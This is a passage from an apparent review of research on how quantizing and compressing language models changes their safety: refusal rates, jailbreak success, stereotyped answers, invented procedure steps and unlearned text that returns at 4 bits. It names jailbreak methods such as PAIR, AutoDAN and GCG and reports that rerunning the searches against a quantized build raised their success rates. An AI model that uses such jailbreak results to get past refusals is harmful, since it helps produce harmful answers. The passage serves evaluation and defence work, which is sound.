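QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest that the weights QUIK leaves unquantized may carry some of Llama's safety training, but that would not explain why it did worse than AWQ on Mistral. A simpler possibility is that QUIK badly damaged Mistral in general. The QUIK build's accuracy on a factual question-answering benchmark fell from 0.72 to 0.52, while the other two 4-bit Mistral builds stayed within 0.02 of the original.

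Bit width does not reliably predict safety either. Going from 4 to 2 bits with QUIP# made almost no difference to Llama's safety but made Mistral another 9 points less safe. On Llama, the 2-bit AQLM build was safer than the 4-bit QUIP# build.

### Smaller and reversed effects

Researchers disagreed from the start about how quantization affects safety. According to *Silent Alarm* (2026), Hong and colleagues (2024) found that 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. Kumar and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite tendency. *AQUA-LLM* (2025) cites them for showing that fine-tuning and quantization together can make a model more susceptible to prompt injection, an attack that inserts new instructions into the model's input.

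In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) aimed to extend Kumar and colleagues' work and got mixed results. They wrote 56 questions, covering seven harmful topics at eight levels of severity, and put them to Vicuna 13B v1.5, an older chat model built on Llama 2. They asked each question plainly and with six other kinds of prompt. Among these, PAP uses persuasive arguments, and PAIR has another model rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies. AutoDAN and GCG search automatically for wording that gets past a refusal.

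Search-based attacks can be direct, where the search runs against the quantized model, or transferred, where prompts that worked on the original model are reused on the quantized one. This distinction doesn't apply to the simpler prompts. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, based on human labels.

| Prompt | Original | AWQ, direct | AWQ, transferred | GPTQ, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
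| Plain question | 33.9 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 39.3 |
| Misleading context | 30.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Role play | 69.6 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 62.5 |
| PAP | 80.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 73.2 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 85.7 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 66.1 | 42.9 | 48.2 |

Belkhiter and colleagues conclude that quantization makes a model more robust to transferred attacks but potentially more vulnerable to direct ones. The human labels clearly support the first claim, but they support the second only for the plain question, which the AWQ build answered in six more of 56 cases. PAIR also seems to work better on the AWQ build when a keyword search or a GPT judge does the labelling, but the human labels show its success rate falling by 9 points.

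The resistance to transferred attacks offers limited reassurance. GCG tunes its wording to one set of weights, so that wording works less well on a quantized copy. An attacker who has the quantized build can rerun the search on it, which raised GCG's success rate on the AWQ build from 42.9 to 66.1 percent. AutoDAN already succeeded on every question with the original model, so its success rate could not rise on a quantized build.

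A more recent comparison looks more favourable to compression. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven techniques on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Besides quantization, it covered pruning, which deletes weights, and distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. Its safety score averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of other harmful requests, and avoidance of over-refusal. Each is expressed as a percentage of the original model's result, so 100 means no change.

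Scores are percentages of the original model's score, and every compressed version of Llama scored above 84. With 4-bit weights, AWQ scored 98.0 for Llama and 93.1 for Qwen, while GPTQ scored 84.4 and 86.8. SmoothQuant, which holds weights and activations at 8 bits, scored 101.9 for Llama and 96.3 for Qwen. If the original Llama had scored 90 on all three parts, GPTQ's 84.4 would mean a score of about 76, a loss of 14 points.

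The average can also hide a loss. Suppose a build keeps 85 percent of the original's resistance to jailbreaks and 95 percent of its other refusals. It refuses less of everything, including harmless requests, so its over-refusal result improves to 120 percent of the original's. The three results average 100 percent, so the build appears unchanged.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The results depend heavily on the model and the kind of prompt. Kaya tested the same 4-bit format on three small models in two settings. In the forced start, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. In the free start, the model received a jailbreak and began the reply itself. The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies, in points.

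| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. A researcher who tested only one model in one setting could have concluded that quantization weakens refusal, strengthens it or has no effect on it.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because studies usually change the model family along with the size. Kaya cites Park and colleagues (2026), who found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Von Rad and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion weights and found that larger ones generally withstood compression better, but they measured only mathematics and text prediction at those sizes. It is still unclear whether refusals also withstand compression better in larger models.

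Methods that use the same number of bits can also have different effects on one model. In Kaya's forced start, four 4-bit formats changed Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies by between −0.7 and +8.0 points. The Q4_K_M build from llama.cpp didn't change the rate significantly, but an MLX build with the same number of bits per weight did (MLX is Apple's machine-learning software). According to Kaya's summary, *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found a similar pattern, in which some builds changed refusal by up to 57 points but no Q4_K_M build changed it by more than 3.

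Some prompts are too blunt to reveal a loss of safety. The 4-bit AWQ build of Llama lost 0.6 points on XSafety, but 3.6 on the harder questions that Kharinaev and colleagues selected from it. Multiple-choice tests can miss even the deliberate removal of refusals, because a model can pick the safe answer and still help with a harmful request. The original Llama and its abliterated version both scored 73.9 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety.

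The choice of judge changes the measured size of an effect and sometimes its direction. For Qwen2.5-3B in the forced start, the rise was 6.2 points with Kaya's judge model, 11.0 with another judge, and 19.4 with human labels (95 percent interval, 6.0 to 33.4). Von Rad and colleagues checked their own classifier against human labels, and it was right on only 61.5 percent of the jailbreak replies they sampled. It misread refusals written in odd formats, such as words with numbers in place of letters. They advise caution about the absolute jailbreak rates but consider comparisons safer, because the same classifier judged every model. That reasoning holds only if compression doesn't change the style of the replies.

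How responses were judged may also be one reason two teams disagree about Qwen3-4B. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that it complied with more unsafe requests after quantization, while Kaya found no significant change in a model of the same name. Agnihotri and colleagues list the evaluation method among the causes of uneven results, along with task complexity and the coherence of the generated text.

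Sampling is another source of variation, as the spread in Chen and colleagues' AWQ results showed. For the main results, Kaya took the most probable token at each step, which makes a test repeatable but shows only one of the many replies a user might get. More labels changed when Kaya used sampling instead.

### Incapacity that looks like safety

ASR falls when a model refuses more often, but also when the model becomes too damaged to answer. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests to a model and to a heavily compressed build of it, with these results:

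| Reply | Original | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 60 | 45 |
| Useful harmful answer | 40 | 35 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 20 |

The build refused 15 fewer requests than the original, although the drop in ASR from 40 to 35 percent makes it look safer. It tried to answer 55 requests and produced gibberish for 20 of them. Among its 80 coherent replies, 44 percent were harmful, compared with 40 percent for the original. Someone who resends one of the 20 failed requests may get a usable answer.

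Real builds show the same mixture of unsafe answers and errors. When the linguists labelled the answers of the 2-bit QUIP# build of Llama, the share of safe answers was 11.8 percentage points lower than the original's. Unsafe answers accounted for 6.1 points of that loss, and errors, such as gibberish or repeated text, accounted for another 5.6. Two researchers using the same labels could therefore report losses of 12 points and 6 points, depending on whether they counted errors. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting refusals, harmful answers and incoherent replies separately.

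Pruning produces more extreme cases. One pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B in von Rad and colleagues' study fell from 76.8 to 9.3 percent on school mathematics but kept 99 percent of its safety score. A model that has lost so much reasoning ability probably gives poor instructions for anything complicated, harmful or not, and the safety score doesn't show how much of the apparent safety comes from this lost ability.

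At 4 bits, incapacity explains less. Of the main formats that Kaya tried on all three models, MXFP4 damaged text prediction most, but it did not significantly change how harmful Qwen2.5-3B was in the forced start. When Kaya applied only half of the 4-bit rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model already complied with jailbreaks 5.8 points less often, although it predicted text almost as well as before.

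### What an average can tell a rule-maker

The six 4-bit builds in Kharinaev and colleagues' detailed results lost 4.6 points of safety on average, just inside the 5-point limit Kaya uses. Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 8.6. A rule-maker who looked only at the average might decide that 4-bit compression is acceptable, even though three of the six builds lost more than 5 points. In Kaya's free start, the three 4-bit builds became 2.9 points less compliant on average, although one moved by 10.3 points and another moved in the opposite direction.

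The average is also an uncertain estimate of what users face, because researchers choose methods that interest them and none of these studies weighted the builds by how many people run them. The 66 variants come from only four original models, so they are much better evidence about differences between methods than about differences between models.

The spread is the stronger finding because it appears in several studies with different prompts and judges. It makes a general exemption for 4-bit builds, or an exemption for a named method, hard to defend. A regulator who had approved QUIK because of its results with Llama would have let through the Mistral build that lost 8.4 points.

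## An audit of whether quality scores can replace safety tests

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, a June 2026 preprint by independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar, tests whether the quality checks people already run can replace a separate safety test. In his audit of six small models, they could not. Quality held steady or improved in nine builds while the measured refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points.

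The finding that quality scores can miss lost refusals holds up. The size of the losses is much less certain, because the builds that lost the most refusals ran on different software from the originals.

### The hidden-danger rule

Kadadekar scored 51 versions of models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights. Forty are GGUF files, at seven levels from 16 bits down to Q2_K. The other 11 are 4-bit versions, five made with AWQ and six with GPTQ. There is one fewer AWQ version because the AWQ software does not support phi-2, as Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* explains. The baseline for each model is its 16-bit version, or Q8_0 for the two largest, which had no 16-bit version in Ollama, the program that ran the GGUF files. That leaves 45 versions to compare with a baseline.

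Every version answered 735 ordinary prompts, such as requests for summaries or code. BERTScore compares a reply's meaning with a reference answer's, ROUGE-L measures how many words the two share in the same order, and a third score measures coherence. Every version also answered 468 safety prompts, of which 220 test refusal (100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 120 jailbreaks).

A build is a "hidden danger" if its refusal rate is at least 10 points below the baseline and its quality is higher, unchanged or at most 2 points lower. It is a near miss if its refusal rate falls by as much but its quality falls by between 2 and 5 points. The rule picks out builds that a quality check would approve. The table lists all ten builds, with changes in points. The judge figures come from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), a fuller account from the project that produced the data. That report's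 list of dangerous builds omits the two 4-bit Mistral builds.

| Build | BERTScore | Refusals (keyword count) | Refusals (judge model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −44.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −37.44 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −28.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −21.82 |
| Mistral 7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | not listed |
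| Llama 3.2 1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −3.64 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | not listed |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −3.64 |
| Mistral 7B, Q2_K (near miss) | −2.12 | −11.36 | −8.43 |

Seven of the nine hidden dangers are AWQ or GPTQ builds. The other four AWQ and GPTQ builds are all of Qwen models, and their refusal rates, measured by keyword count, fell by 14 to 48 points. Their quality fell too, so a quality check might have stopped them.

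### Keyword counts and judge labels

The GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B is the most extreme case. By keyword count, the original model refused 206 of the 220 prompts and the quantized build refused 56. Meanwhile, BERTScore rose by 8.49 points, ROUGE-L by 27 and coherence by 18. Someone who looked only at these quality scores would have concluded that compression had improved the model.

Labels from the judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, showed a smaller loss, from 100 to 55.7 percent. Kadadekar describes Gemma's labels as the primary ones, but the refusal losses in the paper's main table match Banterhearts' keyword counts. The two methods give very different results for some models. In the Q4_K_M build of Mistral, the refusal rate was 22 percent by keyword count and 93 percent by Gemma's labels, because Mistral tends to refuse in wording that the keyword list does not contain.

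Using the judge's labels instead of the keyword count would remove all three GGUF builds from the table, because no GGUF build of any model lost as much as 10 points of refusal by those labels, even at Q2_K. The table also omits a borderline case. By the keyword count, the Q4_K_M build of Llama 3.2 3B lost exactly 10 points of refusal, and it lost 0.89 points of BERTScore, so it meets the rule as written. By the judge's labels, it refused every prompt, as the original did.

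Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9 percent of them, and on 91.1 percent of the AdvBench replies, which suggests that Gemma's labels are not idiosyncratic, though no person labelled any of the replies. Kadadekar adds that none of the ten builds changed category. This result is hard to interpret because the categories seem to rest on keyword counts, and using Gemma's own figures would already have removed three builds.

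The sample is also small for detecting the milder cases. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) estimates that the refusal tests can reliably detect a fall of about 18 points. Only the first five builds in the table fell by more than that, and they did so under both ways of counting. All five are AWQ or GPTQ builds of models with about 3 billion weights or fewer.

### A second change at the same time

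Those five builds differ from their baselines in software as well as compression. The baselines ran in Ollama, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran through Transformers, Hugging Face's software library. Banterhearts lists this difference among the study's limitations. Kadadekar names the software in an appendix but does not discuss the difference as a limitation.

The same project had already shown that software can matter this much. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 136* (2026), uncompressed Llama 3.2 1B refused about 54 percent of the AdvBench requests and 50 percent of the jailbreaks when run in vLLM and TGI, two programs for serving models. The 4-bit and 8-bit builds in Ollama refused 88 to 98 percent of the same prompts. The uncompressed model was therefore much less safe than its compressed copies, at least by keyword count.

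The most extreme build, a GPTQ version run in Transformers, refused 25.5 percent of the 220 prompts, while the original in Ollama refused 93.6 percent. In vLLM and TGI, the model refused 54 of 100 AdvBench requests and 60 of 120 jailbreaks, or 52 percent overall. If Transformers behaves like vLLM and TGI, roughly 42 points of the 68-point gap come from the change of software and 26 from compression. This split is only a guess, because nobody in the project tested Transformers in that comparison. For Llama 3.2 3B, the software gap was much smaller, at about 6 points on a safety score that also covers bias and truthfulness, so compression may account for more of that model's loss.

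The most likely cause is the chat template, the markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. A GGUF file contains its own template, while the other programs take theirs from separate files. Banterhearts suggests that these templates differ but does not prove it, and it states that all formats of a model received the same prompt templates in the safety tests. The quality scores also suggest a difference, because rounding weights to 4 bits should not raise ROUGE-L by 27 points, whereas a different prompt format could easily change the length and style of the replies.

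Running the uncompressed models in Transformers on the same 220 prompts would have settled the question. Kadadekar had already loaded these models outside Ollama for another experiment, so the control would have taken little extra work.

### Correlations that cancel out

A single bad build might be an accident, so Kadadekar also tested whether quality and safety move together in general. To be a useful substitute for a safety test, a quality score would need a strong positive correlation with it in every model, on a scale from −1 to +1. Kadadekar compared three quality scores with six safety scores, both as raw values and as changes from the baseline, for a total of 36 pairings. In every pairing, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others.

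Pooling the models hides such differences. Suppose every build of one model that loses 10 points of refusal also loses 5 points of quality, while every such build of a second model gains 5 points of quality. Quality predicts refusal perfectly within each model, but in the combined data the two patterns cancel and the correlation is zero. If more of the builds come from the first model, the pooled correlation is positive, and a tester who relies on it will approve the worst builds of the second. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data differs from the trend within each group.

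In the real data, the correlation between BERTScore and refusals was +0.94 across the builds of Qwen2.5 1.5B and −0.69 across the builds of phi-2. The pooled correlation was +0.13, which Banterhearts reports as not statistically significant.

The count of 36 out of 36 doesn't establish that models differ in how quality relates to safety, because chance alone would produce nearly the same count. Each correlation within a model rests on at most eight builds, so its sign can easily be an accident. If quality and safety were unrelated and each of the six models had an even chance of a positive or negative sign, all six would agree in only one of every 32 pairings, and about 35 of the 36 would split. The count does fit the more basic point that testers can't rely on either pooled or single-model correlations. Kadadekar's case rests mainly on the dangerous builds.

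### A screen based on how refusals are worded

Kadadekar also noticed that the builds that refused less often worded their remaining refusals differently. The original Llama 3.2 1B usually opened with the same few words, while its GPTQ build used more varied openings and longer refusals. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) turns this into a warning score, using the change from the baseline in each of four features:

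- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the share of openings that are distinct
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread more evenly over many of them
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

The formula is

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of one change, rescaled so that the smallest change among the builds is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with lost refusals. For the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points. Banterhearts lists 56.8 points as the largest fall for any build, which would make this φ about 0.59 if the smallest change is near zero. Combining it with the other three features gives an RTSI of 0.43. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high risk.

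With the cutoff at 0.10, the screen sent all ten dangerous builds for safety testing and left 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group. But Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoffs using the same 45 builds, which tends to make a screen look better than it is. As a partial check, Kadadekar left out each build in turn, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scored the one left out. The screen still caught all ten, but the features and cutoffs, which had been chosen using all 45 builds, stayed fixed. Even without this problem, catching ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72 percent. Kadadekar looked for public data on which to test the screen and found none with the necessary replies.

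There is also some circularity, because a build that only changes its wording can show both a lower keyword refusal rate and a higher RTSI. In two of the ten builds, the judge found only a 3.6-point loss, and the screen may have detected little more than new phrasing.

The screen also doesn't save much work, because a tester has to send harmful prompts to both versions and identify the refusals before calculating the RTSI. Counting the refusals would then catch all ten builds, since a 10-point fall in that count is part of the rule. Kadadekar reports that the change in refusal rate caught only eight, but that comparison presumably used a different count from the one in the rule.

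### Looking inside the models

A warning sign inside the model would be more useful, since checking it might not require generating and labeling replies. Kadadekar looked for one in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds and their six uncompressed originals. The experiment comprised 5,100 runs, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146*.

One probe measured the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply, where a refusal usually begins. AWQ increased this uncertainty and GPTQ reduced it, but both methods produced dangerous builds. A second probe compared the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, before and after compression. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including the dangerous ones. Changes in the model's general confidence did not predict which builds were dangerous either.

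The remaining probe did find an effect. Kadadekar defined "safety-associated" neurons as the 5 percent in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in the others, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in the dangerous builds as in the rest, so it could not be used to identify the dangerous ones.

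These failures are weaker evidence against internal probes than they appear. The four compressed builds outside the dangerous group were the Qwen ones, which had also lost refusals and were left out of the group only because their quality fell. The experiment therefore included no compressed build that had kept its refusals. It did not test the GGUF builds, most of which had kept theirs. The results would also make sense if software caused much of the refusal loss. The originals in this experiment did not run in Ollama, so a difference between Ollama and the other software would not have shown up as a change inside the model.

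### Why a refusal test is still necessary

The audit tested small models, the newest from 2024, on single-turn prompts in English. Every version gave its most probable reply, so the audit cannot show how compression interacts with random sampling. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) sets out to measure that interaction across nine models and six temperatures. The audit's paper includes a checklist for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, but there is no sign yet that it has passed peer review, and Banterhearts describes its findings as preliminary.

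Given these limits, the audit does not support Banterhearts' claim that AWQ and GPTQ are "categorically more dangerous" than GGUF at 4 bits. Supporting it would require running all the formats in the same software, or at least running an uncompressed control in each program.

The case against relying on quality scores is stronger because it doesn't depend on what caused the loss. The judge found that refusals had fallen by 22 to 44 points in five builds, but BERTScore did not drop by even one point in any of them. A company that converted its model to one of these formats and moved it to new software would have missed the loss if it had checked only BERTScore, but would have detected it by counting the converted model's refusals in the new software.

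Another team found that quality scores can also miss safety losses in larger models. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* covers 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. One of them, Mistral-7B, lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent. Because the study compressed the conversation cache, it supports the general point about quality scores but not the figures for any AWQ or GPTQ build.

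Skipping the safety test would also have saved Kadadekar little time. Generating the safety replies for all 51 versions took about 35 hours on a graphics processor and judging them took another 15, or roughly one hour per version in total. Generating the replies for the quality scores took about 40 hours. Both the safety test and the quality check would take longer on larger models.

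## Failures that refusal tests miss: stereotypes, invented steps and recovered knowledge

Kadadekar's audit gives testers good reason to count refusals as well as check quality. But a model can refuse every harmful request and still produce stereotypes unprompted, add steps to a written procedure, or reproduce text that its developer had tried to remove. Researchers have reported all three failures in compressed models, though the evidence that ordinary quantization causes them is strong only for the recovered text.

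### The real size of a "2-bit" build

Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, built *QuantiBias* to measure the stereotypes that models introduce in open-ended answers. He mainly tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, at 16 bits and in several smaller builds. He calculated each build's effective bits per weight by dividing the total stored size of its weights by the number of weights, rather than relying on the bit width in the build's name.

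One build labeled 2-bit averages 2.789 bits per weight. Its feed-forward layers average 2.14 bits, but its attention layers use 3.55 and its output layer uses 4.53. Its 27 billion weights occupy 9.4 GB, compared with 6.75 GB at exactly 2 bits. The build labeled 4-bit averages 5.235 bits per weight. Across the mixed-precision builds of Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B, the actual average was 11 to 40 percent above the label.

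Ferrara's own measurements show that these builds are less compressed than their labels suggest. But in an article on the policy implications, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), he mistakenly writes that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14. That range is roughly how many times smaller the builds are than the original.

### Stereotypes in open answers

The main probe has 320 prompts in eight languages, covering 13 social categories. In one prompt, a user is planning workshops in Lisbon and Havana and asks whether to enforce a strict schedule in each city. The model answers every prompt several times, and a judge model decides whether each answer endorses a stereotype. Ferrara used Qwen3-8B, a smaller model related to the tested one, as the routine judge and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an independent judge. The table gives percentages for Qwen3.6-27B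 when it answers without reasoning first.

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Unbiased multiple-choice answers | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| Stereotyped open answers, independent judge | – | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| Stereotyped open answers, Qwen judge | – | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

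The independent judge found a stereotype in about a quarter of these builds' open answers, but the refusal and multiple-choice tests revealed no problem in any of the builds. The refusal tests covered only direct requests, and Kaya's results suggest that jailbreaks are more likely to reveal a change. Over-refusal was also stable, but at about 33 percent of harmless requests, which is too high to be "near-ideal", as Ferrara calls it.

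How alarming the one-in-four figure is depends on what the judge counts as a stereotype. Some of the printed examples are clear, such as the one-bit build telling a user who asked in Arabic whether gay people naturally behave in an affected way that there was a strong link. The 4-bit build had said there was none. Other examples are doubtful. A speech praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador is listed among the genuine endorsements, although the Spanish-speaking user had asked for that praise.

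Ferrara also writes in his article that the prompts he quotes do not ask for generalizations about groups. But in the full version of one prompt, which is in the paper's appendix, a landlord with student and middle-aged tenants behind on rent asks for three versions of a message based on different assumptions. A model that complies can hardly avoid treating the groups differently.

Claude and a second independent judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 85 percent of 160 answers, so the labels are not arbitrary. But both judges could still label too many answers as stereotyped, and Ferrara reports no human labels for the models' own answers that would check this.

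### Whether compression causes the bias

A build that passes standard tests while giving stereotyped answers is enough to show that the tests miss this bias, but not that compression causes it. That would also require the rate for the uncompressed model, and Ferrara reports no 16-bit rate on the main probe from either judge. The original Qwen model may therefore volunteer stereotypes just as often as its builds do.

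The abstract of *QuantiBias* nevertheless calls increased bias the "principal side effect" of quantization. The differences between builds do little to support that claim. Under the independent judge, the rate rose by 2.9 points between 5.24 and 2.79 bits, then stayed flat down to 1.13. The rise is steady only under the Qwen judge, whose labels didn't correlate with either independent judge's on the shared sample. Ferrara acknowledges all this in the paper and treats the rise as provisional.

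He also lists 48 prompts on which the Qwen judge found no stereotype in any of the 4-bit build's six answers but found one in at least one of the one-bit build's six. An independent judge found no biased content in 10 of the 48 flagged answers. The list also leaves out prompts whose answers switched toward neutrality. Because the models sampled their answers at random, some prompts would switch in each direction even if compression had no effect.

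Ferrara then screened Llama, Gemma, Phi, Granite and OLMo models at nominal widths of 8, 4 and 2 bits. The independent judge put every family's bias rate between 20 and 30 percent, with no clear change from 8 bits to 2. Since 8-bit builds usually behave almost exactly like their originals, much of this bias was probably there before compression. But that judge scored only 60 answers per build, so the screen could easily miss a 10-point change.

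A separate set of prompts, from the CEB benchmark, better supports the causal claim. The independent judge found bias in 13.5 percent of the 5.24-bit Qwen build's answers and 23.0 percent of the 2.79-bit build's. With about 960 answers from each, the difference is unlikely to be chance. The figure for the lowest rung was 37.6 percent, but Ferrara describes that rung as a separate model, so only the first rise measures the effect of compression alone. On the main probe, Gemma-4-31B's figure rose from 27.6 percent at 4.90 bits to 31.7 percent at 2.22 bits. If the judge scored 480 answers per build, as the Qwen judge did, that difference is within sampling error.

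Ferrara uses a mathematical version of the idea that small score gaps flip first to explain why refusal survives and open-ended neutrality might not. Suppose rounding adds random noise to the gap between a neutral and a stereotyped continuation, and each bit removed doubles the noise. If the gap starts at two standard deviations of the noise, removing one bit raises the chance of a flip from 2.3 to 16 percent. If it starts at six, the chance rises only to about 0.1 percent. Refusal may have the larger gap because safety training directly reinforces it.

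This account is plausible, but it fits the main probe's results poorly. Going from 5.24 to 1.13 bits should multiply the noise by about 17, but the independent judge's rate rose by less than 3 points. Ferrara accepts that three data points cannot confirm the formula.

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, report mixed effects across 13 benchmarks. Quantization could reduce toxicity and did not significantly change sentiment, but aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21 percent of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Responses the model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change, which fits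 the idea of small gaps.

Compression below 3 bits therefore probably adds some bias on some kinds of prompt, but *QuantiBias* cannot show how compressing from 16 bits to 4 affects bias. If the original models are just as biased as their compressed builds, the builds will pass a safety-retention test. Ferrara wants a fresh test of open-ended bias for compressed builds, but the originals need it at least as much.

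Letting the model reason before it answers may reduce stereotyping. On Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning lowered the stereotype rate from 4.2 to 2.3 percent at 5.24 bits and from 7.8 to 3.0 percent at 1.13 bits. On Gemma-4-31B it made almost no difference. The 4.90-bit build gave 18 stereotyped answers out of 480 both with and without reasoning, even though it wrote thousands of characters of reasoning. All these figures come from the Qwen judge, so the improvement on Qwen3.6-27B still needs confirming.

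### Invented steps after low-rank compression

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, looked for an error that, unlike bias, a reader could spot only by checking the answer against its instructions. Their main finding concerns low-rank compression, which is not a form of quantization. This method replaces a large grid of weights with the product of two narrower grids, keeping the strongest patterns and discarding the weakest.

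They gave each model two written procedures and asked it to list the steps of one. Each procedure had ten ordered steps and an eleventh that applied only under some condition. They counted the steps in the model's list that came from other procedures in the test's collection. The table shows how many such steps compression added per query. Mistral and Llama answered 144 queries per build, and Qwen answered fewer.

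| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Added steps per query | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, mild | 1.069 | +1.73 | 1.08 to 2.42 |
| Mistral-7B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.201 | +2.93 | 2.15 to 3.75 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.176 | −0.15 | −0.38 to 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, mild | 1.089 | +0.06 | 0.00 to 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Low-rank, stronger | 1.290 | +1.29 | 0.74 to 1.88 |
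| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.289 | +0.07 | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | Low-rank | 1.17 | +0.21 | 0.04 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

Kennedy and Kennedy treat a perplexity of up to 1.15 times the original's as the usual limit for accepting a compressed model. The mild Mistral build is well within that limit but added nearly two wrong steps to each list. The pruned Mistral build added none, although its perplexity exceeds the limit. A team choosing between the two by perplexity would therefore pick the build that adds wrong steps.

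However, Mistral is the only model with a build that clearly meets the perplexity limit and still shows the failure. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen build as within the limit, but its 1.17 is above 1.15. The Llama build that met the limit added almost no steps, and the one that did add steps would have failed the perplexity check. Kennedy and Kennedy also write that the failing builds passed MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they don't give the scores.

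"Invented" is slightly misleading here because the count includes steps that the model copied from the other procedure in its prompt, so some errors may be mix-ups. The count also leaves out any step written in entirely new words. The models only listed procedures and never carried one out, but a software agent acting on such a list could do real damage with one wrong step.

Quantization did much better than low-rank compression in the same study. A moderately quantized build passed despite having more perplexity damage than a low-rank build that failed. A more heavily quantized build failed, but it added only 0.10 steps per query, or one wrong step in every ten lists. This result is a reason to include a procedure test when a quantized model will run as an agent, but it isn't evidence that ordinary 4-bit builds invent steps.

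Kennedy and Kennedy attribute the difference to how the errors are arranged. Low-rank compression leaves errors in a few consistent patterns, whereas the errors from pruning are scattered. They propose a screen that needs only the original and compressed weights. It flags a build if the eight strongest patterns hold more than 0.7 percent of the total squared error and that error exceeds 1 percent of the total squared size of the original weights. The screen classified six Mistral and Llama builds correctly, but Kennedy and Kennedy had fitted the thresholds to those same builds. They do not claim that it can tell a safe quantized build from an unsafe one.

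### Knowledge that returns at 4 bits

Developers sometimes need to make a model forget something, such as a person's private details or a copyrighted book. Retraining without that text is usually too expensive, so they adjust the finished model instead, which is called unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) that rounding the adjusted model's weights to 4 bits can undo much of the forgetting. A refusal test would not reveal this, because a question about a book isn't a harmful request.

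The tested models had learned either the Harry Potter books or a set of BBC news articles. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text less well. Another, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats that text as an answer the model should disfavor. Gradient ascent alone left the models unable to answer questions about anything they were supposed to keep. To prevent this, developers either continue training the model on the text to be kept or penalize it for drifting from the original model's predictions on that text.

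The table shows how closely each model's continuations of the Harry Potter text matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

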